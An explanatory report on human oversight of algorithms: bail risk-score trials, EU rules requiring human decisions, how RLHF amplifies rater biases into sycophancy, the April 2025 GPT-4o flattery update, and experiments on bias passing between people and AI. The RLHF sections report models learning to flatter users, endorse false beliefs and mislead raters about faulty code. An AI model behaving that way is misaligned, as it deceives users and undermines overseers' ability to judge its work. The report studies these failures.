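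Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new offence, and cash bail for someone who would not have offended without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the trial can still show whether the score made it more or less common.

Because a random draw created the two groups, they should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If two more of these people per 100 get signature bonds when judges see the score, two fewer must get cash bail, whatever the total number is. The comparison assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. It would be misleading if, for example, judges told people their scores and this frightened some into behaving.

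This method gives the difference between two arrangements' error rates, but not the error rate of either. No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, so researchers can only calculate upper and lower limits on how much better or worse the score would have done.

| Comparison | Missed dangers | Unnecessary cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the score, against judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
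| Score alone, against judge alone | Generally no significant difference | Significantly more |
| Score alone, against judge with the score | Similar to the row above | Similar to the row above |

Whether the judge is better than the score alone depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed danger. The published paper gives the threshold for new crimes, and an earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the other two thresholds.

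| What the judge is trying to prevent | How often it happened | The judge is preferable if unnecessary bail is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 18% | 1.63 times as bad |
| Any new crime | 25% | 1.78 times as bad |
| A new violent crime | 5% | 0.35 times as bad |

Below these thresholds, the data don't support either side. The threshold is lowest for violent crime because so few people commit violent crimes, which means nearly all cash bail is unnecessary by that standard. The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judges.

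The full trial found no benefit either. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. The researchers offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate risky from safe people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail also seemed to deter very few people, as they estimate that only about 5% would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

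If that estimate is right, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on crime. Showing judges the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If it changed about that share of decisions, and 5% of those involved people whom bail could deter, the outcome could have changed in only about three cases per 1,000.

It also makes the definition of a correct decision rather odd. A judge who sets cash bail for someone who would commit a crime on a signature bond counts as right, even if the person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only the outcome under a signature bond, and that considering it together with the outcome under cash bail would generally require stronger assumptions.

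### Which judges beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of people with the highest risk scores for new crime. Judges overruled it in 54% of those cases, and in 12% of the cases where it recommended release.

A judge may overrule an algorithm only because they are more lenient than the people who designed it. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of people, the researchers asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They used the strict-and-lenient method to estimate outcomes for people the judges had detained.

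On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random which cases to override. Several other ways of filling in the missing outcomes gave similar results.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, at similar scores and for people with similar recorded facts. Angelova and colleagues therefore think the difference lies in how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic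 factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

According to the study, about one judge in ten beats the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. This makes it hard to let only the best judges overrule the algorithm. Training might be more practical, for example teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering, though nobody has shown that it would turn a weak judge into a good one.

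### Why the studies disagree

In Dane County the judges did better than the score alone, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse. One reason is probably that the scores differed in quality, since judges can improve more on a poor score than on a good one. The city had developed its tool on local defendants, and the tool predicted nearly as well as a much more sophisticated algorithm.

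The comparisons also differed in that Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. In Dane County, the score alone would have imposed cash bail on about ten more people in every 100 than the judges did. If a quarter of those ten would have committed a new crime, which was the rate in the whole sample, the score would have imposed seven or eight more unnecessary bails and missed two or three fewer people who would have committed one. The score could therefore make more errors than the judges even if it ranked people's risk just as well. The Dane County judges may have been better at distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk people, or they may only have been more lenient than the county's table.

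Judges may also have aims other than prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but public safety did not detectably improve. The scores were explicitly meant to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), but there was no net reduction. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

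The judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other goals. For example, young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because the young seem less to blame. A judge may understand the risk and still give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests. Other goals are less of a problem in the mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, although some may have other aims.

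Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### European laws that require a person

Judges kept the final say in all these places. European law goes further, and in some cases gives people a right to a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Even then, in the case of a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own side and contest the decision. (Police and criminal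 courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.)

If a law covers only decisions made "solely" by a program, a bank could have an employee approve whatever the program recommends and argue that the law doesn't apply because a human decided.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender turned her down, a woman had asked SCHUFA how it scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because the lender makes the decision but usually can't explain the score as the agency can.

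After this ruling, a person's involvement is no longer enough, because the question is how much the decision depended on the score. This is a better question, but it is hard to answer. Dane County's judges followed 76% of the recommendations they saw, but they would have made the same decision in 70% of cases with the score hidden, so the 76% alone doesn't show that they drew strongly on the recommendations. A lender could measure how much its staff depend on a score only by sometimes hiding it from them.

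Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, interpret their output, decide not to follow it, and stop them. The systems that the Act classifies as high-risk include those that assess people's creditworthiness and some that assist judges. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

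Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. But awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled the doctors in Lahore despite their training. The article does not mention the opposite error, automation neglect, although the radiologists reading knee scans made that error far more often.

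These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

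### Oversight in name only

The policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and made two objections. First, the policies assume that people can supervise algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Second, they make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

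The mid-Atlantic results support the first objection, since most judges made the algorithm's decisions worse. Dane County is a partial exception, because letting the score decide there would have led to more unnecessary bail. But it also illustrates the second objection. If the PSA was poor at separating risky from safe people, the commissioners' freedom to ignore it made it easier to accept a tool that added little.

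Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned form of supervision works, before the public and its representatives approve it. Dane County came close to providing that evidence by testing the score together with the people who would use it, which is unusual.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Engineers originally used "loop" for a control system in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A person in that loop can change what the machine does next. Decision systems often lack this return path, so a person described as "in the loop" may receive information without being able to change the result.

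Wilson and colleagues also point out that the law can encourage companies to be vague about human involvement. A company that can say a human took part may escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so it has a reason to mention the human but little reason to describe what they do. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this incentive, at least for scores that other companies rely on. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. Answering the last question usually requires an experiment, because a person who never overrules a machine may be inattentive or may be agreeing with a machine that is right.

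The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples. The Tempe crash also fits, since the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges despite its own part in the crash.

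Blame can also shift from the judge to the algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, possibly because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation has less to fear if that person commits a crime. Shielding judges from blame could be good if they had been detaining people mainly to protect themselves.

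### What a person can add

Courts still have reasons to leave the decision to a judge rather than a score. A judge can respond to reasons. If a defendant explains that they missed court because they were in hospital, a judge can take that into account, but a points table will still count the missed date. People also value being heard, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate, and a judge's reasons give them something to appeal against.

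How much this helps defendants depends on the hearing. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. Judges had generally decided beforehand, from the written report, and typically asked no questions, so defendants had little chance to persuade the human deciding their case. A longer hearing before the decision might help them more than a judge's power to overrule the score.

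A judge can also use facts that aren't in the data. The best tenth of judges in that city show that this can improve decisions, though it often doesn't for the rest. Some useful facts, such as a drug problem or a lack of money, could be added to the score. Others are too rare or specific to include in any dataset, so a person will have to notice them.

The third reason is accountability. Imai (2025) lists it among the reasons people still make high-stakes decisions, since we may want to hold "someone, rather than something" responsible. Unlike an algorithm, a judge can face an appeal, discipline or an election. Elish's objection applies if the person had no real control, but a judge who is free to ignore the score has it.

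Accountability does not always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a contested election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably responding to the risk of damaging press coverage, which comes from releasing the wrong person but not from jailing someone before trial who would have returned to court.

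Written reasons for every override might work better. They would give the defendant something specific to challenge and let a court record how often overrides are right, as Meehl proposed. The court would eventually learn whether a lenient override was right, but for a harsh one it would still have to estimate what would have happened if the judge had followed the score, for example by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

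## Human ratings used to train chat assistants

Developers use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to train the chatbot that everyone else will talk to, so a rating has a much wider effect than a judge's decision to overrule a risk score, which changes one defendant's case. With ratings, the person rather than the machine gives the advice, and the training method determines how much weight it gets.

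The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already write reasonable answers, and train it to write the kind that people rate highly.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained assistant

A rater reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring each answer, because two raters can agree on which answer is better even if they would score them differently.

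Training needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers use the raters' choices to fit a reward model. This is usually another language model, adapted to give any answer a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links those scores to choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. These gaps add up, so the formula also covers comparisons nobody has made. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, it predicts that 69% would prefer A to C. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

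Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. With no other constraint, it would drift towards odd text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average score − β × distance from the starting model,

where β is the strength of the penalty. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution, which real training only approximates:

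new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(score ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

The method developed over about five years. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and video-game players. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used them in 2020 to train a model to write summaries, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used them in 2022 to train a language model to follow instructions.

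Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, needs no separate reward model. It scores each answer as β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) and adjusts the assistant until those scores fit the raters' choices. Developers also now combine ratings with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, as well as for answers that users like. The trained assistant's behaviour depends on how the company weights these rewards.

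### How 55% becomes 88%

Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one. The gap between the answers' fitted scores is log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the assistant now gives the flattering one in 88% of the cases where it gives either.

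| Raters who prefer the flattering answer | Its share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

At a penalty strength of 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split. As the penalty weakens, the assistant comes closer to always giving the majority's choice. In the main example, 45% of raters wanted the plain answer, but the assistant gives it only 12% of the time. DPO gives the same result, because 0.1 × log(7.4) is again 0.20.

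Amplifying raters' preferences is often useful. If 55% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the same arithmetic means that an assistant giving one of the two will give the correct one 88% of the time, so unreliable ratings can still produce a good assistant. But the method also amplifies raters' slight biases by the same amount.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model. If a model choosing between two answers gave the flattering one 1% of the time, training would raise that to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is already confident of its answer, whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify.

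They also tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

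### Raters disagree, even with themselves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on the assumptions that each rater has a preference, that the rating captures it, and that combining many ratings averages out the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect stable preferences, some reflect preferences that form only when the rater is asked, and some reflect no preference at all.

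A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how unstable ratings can be. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. A rater who has a settled preference but acts on it only 80% of the time would also reach 68%, since the two choices would match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

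Ratings also differ between groups of people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently, so how an assistant behaves depends partly on who the raters are.

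A single score per answer can't represent disagreement among raters. If half of raters want tables and half hate them, the Bradley–Terry model gives tables no value, even though almost no rater is indifferent to them. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), training on pairs with opposite preferences also tended to make reward models respond to irrelevant features such as text format.

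One possible solution is to adapt the assistant to each user, and the estimated gains are large. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed votes from Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They calculate that picking from ten models' answers to suit both the question and the user would beat the best single model 65% of the time, compared with 54% for picking to suit the question alone. But the calculation assumes that the developer knows each user's tastes and that those tastes don't change.

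Tests with real people have been less encouraging. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the pooled ratings of about 1,500 people and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the same people talked to both models without knowing which was which. They liked both more than an ordinary model, but liked the personalised model only marginally more than the pooled one.

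### Length, accuracy and confidence

Arena's votes show what people reward when given no criteria. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI judge to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. With everything else equal, an average user would choose as follows.

| Comparison | How often the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 7 against accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 against accuracy 7 | 57% |
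| One standard deviation longer against average length | 60% |
| With a table against without one | 54% |

People clearly punish bad answers, but they prefer a perfect answer to a fairly good one by less than they prefer a longer answer to one of average length. Some of this preference for length may be reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. The AI judge's mistakes also probably make accuracy look less important than it is. Still, by the earlier arithmetic, a 60% preference becomes 98%, so even a partly reasonable preference for length could make an assistant long-winded.

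People's stated priorities are a poor guide to how they respond to these concrete features. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the same 2023 ratings as Kirk and colleagues. Before rating any answers, participants had said they cared most that answers were helpful, factual and fluent. Their ratings of 29,347 answers were linked at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal wording as with text measures designed to capture the qualities in the survey. Part of the mismatch comes from the measures, since a word count is weak evidence of whether an answer is factual. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favour models that were strong on the qualities they had said they valued.

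The evidence that raters like confident answers is weaker. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were. In Arena's votes, though, an assertive answer wins only about 49% of the time against an equally accurate one without assertive wording. Users differed a lot, so a developer whose raters happened to like assertiveness could still make its assistant more assertive by training on their ratings.

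### Agreement and criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice, even though those replies left them less willing to apologise or make amends.

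This comparison included only endorsement and disapproval, so people may have liked the endorsement or disliked the criticism. Other experiments suggest it was mostly dislike of the criticism. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested five levels of validation in replies to people in personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for openly sycophantic ones.

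Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that instructions that made a chat assistant more accurate also left users less satisfied with it. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to be very agreeable, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the very agreeable version 8.7%. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and trusted the accurate version less. The two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one,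 which already agreed with users most of the time.

Those 200 people did not knowingly choose wrong answers, because the experimenters measured accuracy on different questions. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so a warmer way of disagreeing might have scored better. But if raters mainly mark down criticism, training on their ratings will teach an assistant to hold back objections, which users would find harder to notice than gushing praise.

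When Kirk and colleagues trained models on real ratings, the models became more sycophantic, wrote longer answers and did more to build a relationship with the user, and people again rewarded all three changes. The answers in the original data were short because the experimenters had told the models to stay under 50 words, yet training on the ratings still made the models' answers longer.

### Errors that raters cannot see

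Raters can only reward quality they can perceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training a model on human approval raised the rate at which people misjudged its programs from 31.3% to 45.7%.

A model can learn to mislead raters without being instructed to. If raters approve every program that looks right, a wrong program that looks right gets the same rating as a correct one, and may be easier to write. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because other raters would overlook the same errors.

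### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version's replies flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, the company had recognised a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

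OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out that week, says the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, says the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and to the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

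An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.50 higher. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely:

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Net lead of the flattering answer | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 12% |
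| 0.2 | −0.10 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | +0.10 | 73% |

Neither account gives the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs.

Only some users click thumbs up or thumbs down, so the ratings cover a selected group, as do the arrest records of released defendants. These users are also judging answers that have just confirmed or challenged their own opinions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that assistants become more sycophantic when the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that repeat it.

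OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial release seemed to like it. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

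The trial release was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it measured much the same user judgement that had just helped train the model. Treating its result as independent confirmation is a form of correlation neglect. The testers' view was more independent, but they couldn't quantify it.

One case doesn't show how reliable testers' doubts are. To find out, OpenAI would need to record how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out fine, much as Meehl proposed for clinicians who overrule a formula. The company said that problems with behaviour could now block a launch even when the trial numbers look good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy.

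### Written principles

One remedy is to write down how the assistant should behave rather than leave it implied by raters' choices. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model then picks which of two answers fits the principles better. People can read and dispute these principles, whereas a reward model's slight bias towards agreement isn't written down anywhere.

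A principle has no effect unless developers apply it in training or testing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. Principles can also conflict, and someone still has to decide when support becomes flattery. OpenAI noted in its first account that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

Shapira and colleagues show how to calculate a penalty for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Developers could subtract this fixed amount from the score of each such answer, just enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. In the 55% example, if the flattery consists of endorsing a false belief, subtracting 0.20 returns the two answers to 50% each. This requires a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement by omission or selective framing, and training would tend to increase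 any kind of agreement the program misses.

### AI critiques and AI raters

A rater who can't find the bug in a program may be able to confirm it once somebody points to the line. This is the argument for giving raters AI-written critiques. The critiques help most when the rater can check them, for example by running the code.

When raters have nothing to check an answer against, an AI's help can replace their own judgement. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by a language model shifted people's judgements of how plausible an answer was. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave 410 people subjective labelling tasks, some of them with labels suggested by a model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading a model against those labels then made it look much better, raising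 its score on some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Critiques that only point out possible errors may do less harm, because they don't give the rater an answer as a suggested label does.

Developers can also replace human raters with AI ones, which are cheap and don't tire. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such raters match people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Three chatbots from 2024 or 2025, acting as judges, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Replacing people with these chatbots would therefore have increased the bias towards flattery.

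Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. The share of comparisons in which the models disagreed with the majority of people fell to 32.5%.

AI raters are better at ranking models than at predicting individual people's choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the role of each of their 530 participants. It reproduced the broad ranking of the four models, but it matched people's individual choices much less well than people match their own choices.

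### Paid raters who use chatbots

Some ratings that developers believe are human may already come from machines. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures are for writing tasks. Raters have less reason to use a model when they only have to pick one of two answers, because this takes less effort than writing, but reading two long technical answers properly still takes effort.

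Suppose that people choose the flattering answer half the time and a chatbot chooses it 80% of the time, roughly as in Bharadwaj's experiment. If a third of raters copy the chatbot, 60% of the ratings will favour flattery. Training with a penalty strength of 0.1 then raises the flattering answer's share of the two answers from 50% to 98%, although people had no preference for it.

The usual quality checks could miss raters who copy a chatbot's answers. Developers often look for raters who agree with each other, but two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree more than two who think for themselves. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that a click on A or B also has no writing style to examine. It proposes crediting raters only for information in their answers that a language model could not have supplied. An honest rater who happened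 to agree with the chatbot would presumably earn little credit too. For other problems, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends more routine remedies, including regular calibration tasks for raters whose standards drift and evaluations that control for response length.

### Outcomes that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace raters with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. A reward based on the result doesn't favor flattery or length, and the check can catch errors that a tired rater would miss.

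The reward is then only as accurate as the check. If none of the tests uses an empty file, a program that crashes on empty files still gets the full reward, and training will amplify that error just as it amplifies a rater's. But developers can fix a faulty test once they find it, which is easier than changing what thousands of people like.

Many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether they owe a friend an apology, can't be checked the way a proof can. Cheng's participants asked about conflicts of this kind, and they gave higher ratings to the chatbot that told them they had done nothing wrong.

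## Experiments on bias passing back and forth between people and AI

When a chat assistant is trained on people's ratings, a slight bias in the ratings can become a strong one in its answers. People may also pick up a machine's bias. If their later judgements then train its successor, a small bias could grow with every round.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether bias passes from people to AI and from AI to people in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. They measured a bias in people, trained a neural network on those people's judgements, and then let new people work with the network.

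### From 53% to 65%

First, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each person judged 100 sets, exactly half of which were more sad. They answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first of four blocks, in which they answered "more sad" 56.72% of the time, compared with 51.87% in the later blocks.

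The network learned from those 5,000 answers and then classified 300 new sets, half of them sad. It classified 65.33% as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the same kind of network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
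| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network amplified the participants' bias because their labels were noisy. If the labels had nothing to do with the faces, a network could do no better than always answer "sad", which would match 53% of the labels. The participants' labels were only partly random, so the network exaggerated their bias less than that.

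### What new participants learned

Another 50 people first judged 150 sets on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so on average they had no bias to amplify. They then judged 300 more sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They did so in 32.72% of the cases where the two disagreed.

More importantly, the share of "more sad" among people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, rose from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last. People had learned the network's bias, not just given way to it on particular faces.

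For comparison, the experimenters put people in the network's place. This second group watched earlier participants' answers and then judged new sets. They called 54.8% of the sets sad, which was not significantly more than the original group did. Another 50 participants then saw this second group's answers. The experimenters misled two more groups about whose answers they were seeing.

| Real source | What participants believed | Changed their answer in a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" above baseline |
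|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Whether people switched their answer depended mostly on whether the source was labelled as AI or human. They switched in about a third of disagreements when they believed the source was an AI, even if it was really other people. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the actual source. But the human partners had a bias of only about 5 points, compared with the network's 15, so participants had much less bias to learn from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would learn more from a machine than from an equally biased and equally consistent person.

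### Moving dots and financial managers

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right. They worked with three algorithms that the experimenters wrote by hand. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made large random errors. Participants had to decide how much weight to give an algorithm before seeing its answer, so they could not copy it.

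The accurate algorithm improved people's own judgement, cutting their average error from 15.03 to 13.48 points. The biased algorithm raised their average overestimate from 0.62 to 2.66 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments where people worked with a single algorithm for five blocks.

Afterwards, participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were about equal. The comparison is rough, because it puts a fall in error and a rise in bias on a common scale. Still, people are unlikely to correct for an influence they don't notice.

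The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. Fifty people chose which of six faces of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing these pictures. They chose the white man 32.36% of the time before and 38.20% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.42% to 27.28%. The question has no right answer, so this is evidence that people's choices shifted rather than that they made an error.

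### How much of the loop was closed

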